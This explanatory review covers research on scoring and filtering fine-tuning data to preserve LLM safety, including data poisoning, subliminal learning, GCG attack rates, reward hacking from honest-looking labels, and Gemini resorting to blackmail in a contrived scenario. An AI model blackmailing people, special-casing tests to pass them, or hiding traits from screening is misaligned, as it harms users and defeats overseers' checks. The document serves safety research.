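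DataShield measures compliance instead of harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues first compared Llama 3 8B before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had shifted in the direction associated with compliance. This suggests that the model still detects dangerous requests but answers them anyway, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' interpretation of their ten-pair experiment.

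The method has three steps:

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Subtract the average activation of the refusals from that of the harmful answers. The result is the compliance direction.
2. Choose the layer where the two kinds of answer separate most clearly along this direction compared with the spread within each kind. This was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5.
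3. Project each training answer's average activation onto the direction, and subtract the projection of what the model would have said itself.

Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the end of the prompt instead. The score is the difference between the two projections. If the training answer projects to 3.1 and the end of the prompt to 1.2, the score is 1.9. A refusal of the same prompt that projects to −0.8 would score −2.0. Removing the highest-scoring examples will tend to keep refusals, whereas filtering with a classifier that reacts to the request will tend to remove them.

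Zhang and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between these scores and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. But they calculated it across whole datasets, many of them split into answers that accept and answers that refuse. The correlation therefore shows that the score distinguishes accepting from refusing, but it is little evidence of how well the score orders ordinary Alpaca pairs.

The filtering test is closer to practice. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs, removed the riskiest 20% and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the rest. With Alpaca, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 47.5% without filtering and 14.5% with DataShield. With Dolly, it fell from 80.0% to 37.5%, still about four times the original model's 9.5%. Much of the damage from Dolly evidently comes from pairs outside the riskiest 20%. They did not test removing a random 20%, so part of each improvement could come from training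 on less data.

### Gradients and parameter changes

An activation shows how the model represents an answer. A gradient is more directly relevant because it shows how training on the answer would change the model. However, a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has trainable parameters, and each pair requires a separate gradient.

Reddy and colleagues make this practical with a method called SimpleLoRIF. It computes gradients only for a model's last four blocks of layers, compresses each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 grid, and approximates the grid with two lists of 32 numbers. It treats two pairs as similar if their compressed gradients point the same way. Processing all 939,343 pairs in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight H100 GPUs.

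They first tested the method on models that had begun giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. The separation score is the chance that a random insecure example ranks above a random secure one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.865 on Mistral and 0.604 on Qwen.

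Those scores come from models already damaged by training on the insecure code. Before that training, the scores for the same models were 0.431 and 0.552. The method could trace the damage to its source, at least in Mistral, but a developer could not have used it to predict the damage beforehand.

Predicting ordinary safety damage worked better. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of Tulu 3 pairs with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and removed the 20% of pairs that were most similar. They then fine-tuned four models on the rest, three times each, and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

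| Model | All pairs | Random 20% removed | Gradient-selected 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative and corresponds to a fall of 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. Removing data helped here, unlike in Google DeepMind's test with deleted prompts. Scores on maths, coding and medical questions mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

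Removing data by such a ranking helps only up to a point. For Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as removal rose to 20%, but at 40% removal it was back at 39.0%, slightly above where it started. A developer who turns these scores into weights should therefore lower the weights of only the riskiest pairs.

The filter also removed 39% of the pairs from WildJailbreak, one of Tulu 3's safety subsets, including plain refusals of appalling requests. Pham and colleagues found that such refusals protect a model. The removed pairs were on average 21% shorter than those it kept, so the filter may have tended to keep refusals that explain or redirect. Exempting refusals from the filter might have made the models safer still, but the paper doesn't test this.

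Wang and colleagues' risk score compares each pair's update with two known changes to the model. They fine-tune one copy on 3,000 unsafe pairs, and the change in its parameters gives a danger direction. They train another copy with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, and its change gives a safety direction. For each training pair, they then compute the update that a single step of training would make and add up the following over the model's weight matrices:

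score = (update · danger direction) − (update · safety direction)

The updates and directions are first scaled to length 1. If a matrix's update has a projection of 0.10 on the danger direction and −0.02 on the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.12 to the score. Scaling the updates prevents very short answers, which tend to have large gradients, from dominating the ranking. Without this scaling, the gap in attack success between the riskiest and safest groups shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 percentage points.

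Wang and colleagues also ranked the pairs with a cost model from Ji and colleagues, which reads only the text. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on groups of 1,000 Alpaca pairs:

| Ranking | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Cost model | 70.2% | 7.5% | 34.0% | 15.5% | 15.8% |

The cost model identified the most damaging group just as well as the risk score, but it ranked the other groups less accurately. Across all models and datasets, the gap between the riskiest and safest groups averaged 43.8 points for the cost model and 44.5 or 55.3 for the risk score, depending on which unsafe data defined the danger direction. A developer who only wants to remove the worst pairs can get much of the benefit from a cost model, which is far simpler to run. Graded weights also require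 the middle groups to be in the right order, and the risk score was clearly better at this. It ordered all five groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings, compared with one of six for the cost model.

That record somewhat overstates how well the risk score works. The score depends on which version of the model computes the updates, and Wang and colleagues chose versions whose safety was especially sensitive to small changes. In three of the 12 settings, they passed over the most sensitive version. They say they did this when its scores failed to predict the damage consistently, so the test results influenced their choice. In one setting, using an insensitive version reduced the gap between the riskiest and safest groups from 68.7 to 37.3 points. The method is also laborious because it needs two reference training runs and a trial fine-tuning run before it can score any pairs.

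### A weight that changes during training

The scores described so far are fixed before training, but a pair's effect can change as the model changes. Wang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly pairs. Early on, its parameters moved quickly in the danger direction while its average safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. The same small movement therefore reduced safety more late in training than early.

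*Antibody* recalculates the weights at every step. For each pair, it compares the probability the model gives to the training answer with the probability it gives to a stock refusal of the same request:

r = log π(answer) − log π(refusal)

It then divides r by a constant τ, called the temperature, and applies a softmax across the batch:

weight = exp(r / τ) / sum of exp(r / τ) over the batch

A pair counts less when the model still prefers to refuse. Here is the calculation for a batch of two pairs, with invented probabilities and a temperature of 5 chosen for illustration:

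| Pair | log π(answer) | log π(refusal) | r | exp(r / 5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about bleach and ammonia | −12 | −15 | 3 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Phishing email | −18 | −14 | −4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A lower temperature makes the difference sharper. At 1, the phishing email's weight would be below 0.001.

If training weakens the model's refusals, the weights become less protective. Suppose r for the phishing email rises from −4 to 1 while r for the warning stays at 3. The email's weight doubles to 0.40, which trains the model further towards compliance. *Antibody* tries to prevent this feedback loop with extra safety training before fine-tuning begins. One part of this training flattens the model's loss on harmful answers, so that their gradients are small. Another trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update.

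One test added the parts one at a time when fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 1,000 pairs, of which 80% were maths problems and 20% were harmful. After ordinary training, 23.9% of replies were harmful. The flatter loss reduced this to 13.0%, adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal training reduced it to 1.2%. The weights lowered maths accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, still above the 10.9% from ordinary training.

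The method worked much less well on AlpacaEval, the only general instruction data in the tests. It reduced harmful replies from 39.5% to 24.2% but also lowered the task score from 61.4% to 58.1%. In a maths dataset, the harmful pairs are the only ones a model might refuse, whereas general instructions include many sensitive but legitimate requests.

The formula causes two further problems for instruction data. First, it sums log probabilities over the whole answer, and its derivation assumes that answers have similar lengths. A sound 400-token explanation with a log probability of −200 would get almost no weight next to an 18-token phishing email. Averaging over tokens would reduce the bias against long answers. Second, refusals in the training data would get low weights, because a refusal is rarely much more probable than the stock refusal it is compared with, so a developer would have to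 exempt them.

### The results side by side

In the table, "before" is the attack success rate after ordinary training on all the data, and "after" is the rate after training with the method. The figures for SEAL, SAFT and SOT come from *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*. Those for LARF and DataShield come from Zhang and colleagues, who timed both on Llama 3.

| Method | Model | Data | Attack success, before → after | Task score, before → after | Extra compute |
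|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 SlimOrca pairs, 10% harmful | 42.6% → 36.1% | 3.76 → 3.79 out of 5 | 5 minutes |
| SAFT | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 42.6% → 39.5% | 3.76 → 3.80 | 7 seconds |
| SOT | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 42.6% → 19.7% | 3.76 → 3.90 | 11 minutes |
| LARF | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 Alpaca pairs | 47.5% → 18.0% | Not given | 10 minutes |
| DataShield | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 47.5% → 14.5% | Not given | 30 minutes |
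| SimpleLoRIF | Llama 3.1 8B | 939,343 Tulu 3 pairs | 11.7% → 7.0% | Maths: 68.5% → 67.5% | 1 hour on 8 GPUs |
| Risk score | Llama 3.1 8B | Groups of 1,000 Alpaca pairs | No filtering run; 65.8% for riskiest group, 0.4% for safest | Not given | Three preparatory training runs and a gradient per pair |
| *Antibody* | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 maths pairs, 20% harmful | 23.9% → 1.2% | Maths: 10.9% → 15.1% | Extra safety training; a refusal scored for every pair at every step |

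Only rows with the same data can be compared directly. SEAL, SAFT, SOT and *Antibody* were tested on finding harmful pairs that the researchers had planted, which a good classifier might also find. LARF, DataShield and the risk score were tested on ordinary data, where the problem is much subtler. The safety tests also differ, since the SimpleLoRIF row measures resistance to an optimised attack, while most of the others use plain harmful requests, and each team chose its own judge.

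Even the same experiment can give different results in different papers. Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 1,000 random Dolly pairs had an attack success rate on HarmBench of 51.0% in the LARF paper and 13.0% in Zhang and colleagues' runs. SEAL was no better than random selection in the SOT team's test, but in Zhang and colleagues' test with 10,000 Alpaca pairs it cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 21.5%. LARF came a close second to DataShield in that test. But in Wang and colleagues' test on Llama 2, fine-tuning on the Dolly group that LARF rated riskiest gave an attack success rate of only 1.3%, compared with 15.8% for the middle group.

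Zhang and colleagues' tables also contain some oddities. SEAL's 1,000 riskiest and 1,000 safest pairs gave almost identical attack success rates in 17 of 18 comparisons, and some rows for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 repeat the same numbers. The Llama 3.1 figures used here don't have this repetition.

### Using one model's scores for another

Scoring data with a small model and training a large one would save a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues report that data selected with one model can benefit another. SimpleLoRIF's scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model helped models from three families, including one model 13 times as large.

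Wang and colleagues tested, group by group, whether one model's risk scores apply to another model. Scores from Qwen3-8B ranked all five Dolly groups correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The order also held between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 in both directions, but with less precision. Attack success was 4.7% when Llama 3.1 trained on the Dolly group its own scores rated safest, and 28.0% when it trained on the group Qwen3's scores rated safest. Scores from another model are thus better for finding pairs to remove than for confirming that pairs are safe.

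Transfer can also fail when the link between the data and the damage is less direct. In the insecure-code experiment, the damaged Mistral model separated insecure from secure code almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, scoring 0.832. The damaged Qwen model scored 0.247 with Mistral's answers, far below chance, so filtering the data this way would have removed mostly secure code.

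### When the starting model is unsafe

Most of these methods assume a model that already refuses harmful requests. If the starting model is unsafe, *Antibody* gives harmful examples higher weights than safe ones. For example, if the model gives the phishing email a log probability of −14 and a refusal −30, then r is 16, and the email gets a weight of 0.93 in the batch with the bleach warning. A model fresh from pretraining could behave this way, so the method is unsuitable for a developer's first round of instruction tuning.

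SEAL and SOT also start from aligned models. DataShield could compute a compliance direction in any model, because the researchers supply both the harmful answers and the refusals. But if the model has never learned to refuse, the direction may reflect only a difference in wording.

Gradient methods can need a model that has already become less safe. SimpleLoRIF detected the insecure code only in models that were already misaligned, and Wang and colleagues deliberately computed the danger part of their risk score from a partly fine-tuned model whose safety was already declining. A very safe model may barely respond to one more risky pair, which makes it hard to tell which pairs are risky.

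A developer with an unsafe starting model could score the data with a different, aligned model and use those scores to weight the data for the unsafe one. The evidence for this is indirect, since both models in each of Wang and colleagues' transfer tests were already aligned. The developer can check the scores with their five-group test, by fine-tuning a small model on each group of scored pairs and seeing whether attack success falls from the riskiest group to the safest. If it doesn't, the developer shouldn't use the scores to set the weights.

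## What filtering fails to remove

A ranking of risky pairs is only useful if removing the worst ones changes the model. If retraining without them leaves its behaviour unchanged, down-weighting them would probably not have helped either, since a weight between zero and one is a partial deletion. Two related studies from 2026 found that deletion fails to remove many behaviours, including one that a text search should have fixed.

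### A known culprit

Rosser and Lee first tested a case with a known source of the problem. They mixed 6,000 pairs of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each of four ranking methods, they ranked all 12,000 pairs, removed the top half and retrained.

The simplest method was an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored each pair from −5 to 5. The second was a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's activations for the trait. The third compared how training shifted the activations on each pair with how it shifted them on prompts that bring out the trait. The last, EK-FAC, used gradients to estimate each pair's influence. Each retrained model answered eight test questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

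| Pairs removed | Financial pairs among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random half | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Top half by activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Top half by probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Top half by LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| All financial pairs | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge left 163 financial pairs in the data, or 2.7% of what remained, but it did as well as a perfect filter. Unlike the ten pairs in Qi and colleagues' experiment, these were mixed with many good ones, and they did no measurable damage.

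Random removal left half the mixture bad, yet misalignment still fell by almost five percentage points, perhaps because the model trained on less data. A filter therefore has to beat randomly deleting the same number of pairs. The number of bad pairs removed is an imperfect guide to how much misalignment remains. EK-FAC removed more of them than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Either the pairs it missed were unusually harmful or results vary a lot between training runs.

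### Traits that survive deletion

The same methods mostly failed on the ordinary habits of an assistant. Rosser and Lee took OLMo 3 7B as it was just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of its SFT data. They picked seven behaviours that differed after this training:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
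- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Researchers removed the 10% of documents that a method ranked highest for each behaviour, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal, then repeated this with 25%. Filtering out 10% was no better than random removal for almost every behaviour except refusal, and filtering out 25% still left most of each behaviour in place. One apparent success, the probe for ethical frameworks, came from a run in which training had largely failed, so the model behaved as it had before SFT in every other respect too.

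The most surprising result is that the model produced wording like "your feelings are valid" just as often after filtering. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained such wording, so a filter that removed 10% of all documents could have caught every one.

Filtering can fail when many documents each contribute a little to a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears in full once the training data supplies 100 units of push towards it. If 100 documents supply one unit each, removing them removes the behaviour. If all 25,000 documents supply 0.02 units each, the total is 500, and removing a quarter of them leaves 375, which is still enough to produce the behaviour in full. No ranking can help in the second case, because every document contributes equally.

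Further tests pointed to something like the second case. Training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, brought out most of the behaviours. In a longer test on presenting both sides, the researchers removed more and more data, but removing the data chosen by the LLM judge never worked better than removing data at random. Deleting the markers for bold text from the training documents didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold.

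Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. SFT may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread across all the data, or the model may already have learned them as part of an assistant character that almost any SFT data brings out. Before SFT, OLMo 3's developers had added a training stage with 100 billion tokens of maths, code, reasoning and instruction-following text, including an earlier public SFT dataset. When Rosser and Lee made the checkpoint from this stage begin its reasoning with "Okay,", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours it matched that model fully.

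That favours the second explanation, but the result on validating users' feelings doesn't fit it well. The checkpoint rarely validated them even when prompted this way, so SFT apparently taught that habit, yet filtering couldn't remove it. When the researchers started from an earlier checkpoint without the additional stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for this behaviour.

To save compute, the researchers trained only a small LoRA adapter on 1% of the data. About half of the resulting model's replies counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the released OLMo model. Some differences between runs may therefore reflect how far each run had turned the model into an assistant. Full training on all the data could make filtering work better or worse.

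One reader of the post also disputed the result for bold text. In the reader's quick replication, removing bold from the right documents, not just the coding ones, helped. The starting checkpoint already used bold in 69% of its answers, so the increase attributable to SFT was much smaller. The reader used different questions and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

### Refusal is easier to remove

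Refusal behaved differently in every test. Filtering reduced it more than random removal did, training on coding problems alone didn't increase it, and starting the reasoning with "Okay," had no effect on it. Rosser and Lee then took the documents that the judge and probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal and added them to the coding-only data. Refusal returned at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top 10%.

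Refusal therefore depends on particular pairs, which helps a developer who wants to strengthen it. But a careless filter, such as one that removes a pair because the request is harmful, can delete much of a model's safety training. Deleting refusals could do more harm than missing the same number of phishing emails.

### Swapping answers and dropping prompts

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, who supervised Rosser and Lee's project, studied the same problem in Gemini at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, so cleaning the SFT data is a natural way to try to improve them.

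The study looked at three unwanted traits in Gemini. In a contrived scenario, the model sometimes resorts to blackmail. When it summarises documents dated 2026, it sometimes expresses doubt that the year is 2026. When a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, it expresses negative emotion.

To locate the source of these traits, they took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained it on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, with answers from different teacher models. The student showed both blackmail and date confusion when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not when trained on the answers OLMo's developers had used, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Students trained on answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also tended to resemble their teachers in these traits.

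The next step was to find which prompts mattered. Of the 10,000 cases, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date, and 540 had an answer that involved roleplay. The date cases turned out to control date confusion, and the roleplay cases turned out to control blackmail.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo data | Present |
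| OLMo data | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

The answers to between 5% and 10% of the prompts were thus enough to create or remove a trait, but dropping those prompts hardly helped. The remaining Gemini answers apparently contained enough related behaviour to preserve the trait, whereas the new answers gave the model examples of what to do instead.

Blackmail was especially easy to introduce. In one run, the student learned from OLMo's answers on all but 89 prompts, where it learned from Gemini's instead. Those prompts came from a safety dataset, and OLMo, Gemini or both had refused each one. They made up less than 1% of the data, but using Gemini's answers on them increased blackmail. A developer who copies refusals from another model may therefore pick up other behaviors too, though the blackmail results were noisy.

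Engels and Nanda list seven explanations for why filtering fails. For blackmail and date confusion, their experiments weaken five of them:

| Explanation | Status after the experiments |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them | Open |
| The remaining answers still suggest an assistant character that has the trait | Open |
| The data tells the model that it is Gemini, so it adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions weakened, because the three traits behaved differently |
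| The answers carry hidden signals unrelated to their meaning | Weakened, because teacher and student began from different parameters |
| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because changing only the answers removed the trait |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait permanently | Weakened for the same reason |

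The two open explanations have different remedies. If the problem comes from mild examples, a stricter filter should eventually work. If it comes from the character that the answers suggest as a whole, only different answers will fix it. In random mixtures of the two sources, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which is mild evidence for the second explanation.

Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the team switched to OLMo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The cause may be Gemini's own SFT prompts or the answers to them, but the team did not investigate further.

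The student trained on OLMo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often, but it also blackmailed least often when it did notice, so lower capability probably doesn't fully explain the reduction. A reader of Google DeepMind's post questioned whether date confusion is peculiar to Google's models. In a quick test, two of Google's open Gemma models doubted the date only slightly more than a Qwen model did.

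### Subliminal learning

The "hidden signals" in the table refer to an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that matched a strict number format, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on them. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although no training pair mentioned owls.

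The same thing happened with more serious traits. A teacher became misaligned after training on insecure code, and students trained on its numbers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but the student still became misaligned.

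A classifier would score all of these pairs as clean. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the hidden traits, but the models did not do so reliably. The researchers also read the data themselves and found no sign of the traits.

The effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. Training on numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. The effect also occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

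A theorem in the paper helps explain this condition. It covers a single small training step, and the reasoning is short if the student learns by reducing squared error. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in the model's output for one input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by Jd, and the student's step towards that output is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

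dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, and it points towards the teacher whenever the student's and teacher's outputs differ. This holds whatever the input is about. If the student starts from other parameters, its matrix is no longer J, and nothing guarantees an overlap. This argument covers one step, but real fine-tuning takes many, so the experiments are the main evidence that the effect matters in practice.

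The simplest precaution for a developer is to avoid training on answers from a model that shares the student's base and has an unwanted trait. A model trained on its own answers, as Qwen3-8B was in López-Ávila and colleagues' study, can't acquire a new trait this way because teacher and student are identical. Using a teacher from another family prevents subliminal learning but not every kind of transfer, since Gemini 3 Flash acquired traits from teachers with different starting parameters.

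### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

A filter can also judge every final answer correctly and still pass data that makes a model worse. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes such a case with GPT-4o-mini. The model received coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. It could cheat by writing code that treated the wrong test as a special case.

The researchers first collected answers under an instruction that encouraged cheating, and the model cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheating, which left 146 examples. A language model did most of the labelling. A researcher checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three more special-cased solutions.

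In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on honest answers to prompts that had originally included an instruction to cheat. With that instruction deleted from the training prompts, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning. Training on the same answers made it cheat less when the instruction stayed in the prompts.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an aim to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Without the instruction, the model learned to think about passing tests even when not asked to. Subliminal learning may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same data made GPT-4o cheat more. Every other model tested also cheated more after training on this data than after training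 on the version with the instruction, although GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often, did become more honest than they had been before training.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports almost as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating answers produces. Commenters objected that the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the two runs differ in more than their answers. Several also asked for a run trained on the code alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the mechanism explains cheating in leading models today.

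Developers often generate answers under a special instruction and then leave that instruction out of the training prompt. When they do, they should score the reasoning as well as the final answer. Scoring parts of an answer separately, as dynamic safety shaping does, would let them give code full weight and suspicious reasoning little or none.

### Swapping preference labels

Filtering works much better when the harmful behaviour comes from mislabelled pairs. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a fault that DPO accidentally introduced in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

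The researchers built a probe from 150 harmful requests on which DPO had caused this change. Like DataShield's compliance direction, the probe was the average activation of the compliant answers minus that of the refusals. For each of 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the accepted answer's, then ranked the pairs by how similar the result was to the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers using a grading rubric, under which compliant answers evidently sometimes scored higher than refusals.

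Goodfire tried three repairs, each followed by a new DPO run from the SFT model:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal; small drop in maths |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No clear drop in maths |

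Swapping labels did more than removing pairs because of how each changes the DPO loss. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(m), where m rises as the model comes to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. Removing the pair deletes this term, while swapping the labels changes it to −log σ(−m), which reverses the direction of training. Swapping resembles a negative weight, except that the pair also contains the refusal the model should learn instead. An SFT example has only one answer, so the nearest equivalent is to replace the harmful answer with a good one.

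Different ranking methods picked different sets of four source models, and the 84% comes from the set that worked best. Removing everything from four of 20 sources also changes the data in many other ways. Still, the result suggests that a developer should check whether risky pairs cluster by source, because lowering the weight of a whole source may catch pairs that individual scores miss.

The probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, against $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge. It gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two did better at the smallest removal tested. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* extends this work by predicting from a preference dataset which behaviours training will strengthen, so that a developer can change the data before training.

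### Removing a skill

Removing a skill is harder than restoring a refusal, because a model can learn the skill from other material. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

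Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than its predecessor, even without the material that was filtered out. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general training in programming, which Moonshot could not have removed without spoiling the product.

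Filtering before pretraining can remove much more, because the model never acquires the knowledge. Anthropic used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. These models knew less about the harmful subjects but were otherwise about as capable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, this made learning the unwanted subject about 7,000 times less compute-efficient. Weighting SFT pairs happens after pretraining and can mostly change how the model uses what it already knows.

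### Choosing weights when deletion may fail

Scores for individual pairs work best when the harmful behaviour comes from pairs that a developer can identify, such as the financial advice or the wrongly labelled preferences. To test whether a given behaviour does, a developer can train one small model without the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and another without a random 10%. If the two models behave alike, giving the highest-scoring pairs a weight between zero and one is also unlikely to help.

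The developer can then look for better answers to the same prompts, preferably from a teacher without the trait. The Gemini experiments suggest starting with both prompts that show the trait directly and prompts on related subjects, since roleplay mattered for blackmail. Negative weights might work where deletion fails, but none of these studies tried them in SFT. Negative weights would be useless against subliminal learning, because no score can identify the pairs that need them.

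People who deliberately disguise harmful data can also get it past screening, so a clean set of scores doesn't guarantee a safe model.

Refusals of harmful requests need protection before training begins. A developer can count them in the data, apply the filter or weights, and add up the weight that remains on them. If a filter leaves 600 of 1,000 refusals at full weight and removes the rest, the model loses 40% of its direct training in refusing, even if every other deletion was correct. Restoring those 400 pairs before training takes little work, but a developer who notices the loss afterward has to train the model again.

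## What filtering and reweighting do to the rest of the model

Filters don't remove pairs at random, so every filter changes the mix of the remaining data. For example, some delete refusals along with harmful pairs. A filter that removes 2% of the English pairs and 20% of the Arabic ones unintentionally leaves the model with a smaller share of Arabic training data. Weights below one have the same effect to a lesser degree.

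### How a filter changed who appeared in pictures

In 2022, for example, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly every such image, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

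To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, but filtering also unintentionally strengthened a bias toward men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. A likely cause is that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

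OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers were biased. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both explanations.

### The correction step by step

OpenAI uses an example with cats and dogs to explain how reweighting corrects the imbalance that filtering causes. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving 50 cats and 25 dogs. A model trained on the remaining photos would generate too many cats. Doubling the loss on every dog photo restores the balance.

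In real data the developer doesn't know in advance which categories have shrunk, so OpenAI had a classifier find them:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset.
2. Train a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from.
3. Give each image in the filtered dataset the weight P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).
4. Fine-tune the filtered model with these weights in the loss.

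If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the cats and dogs example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data. A classifier that recognises only the species gives a dog a probability of 0.6 and a cat 0.43, so their weights are 1.5 and 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the equal balance of the unfiltered data.

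The classifier has to be fairly weak. Every photo that passes the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all of these photos the same score and therefore the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which represents the content of images. The classifier could detect broad categories but could not predict whether the filter would remove a particular picture.

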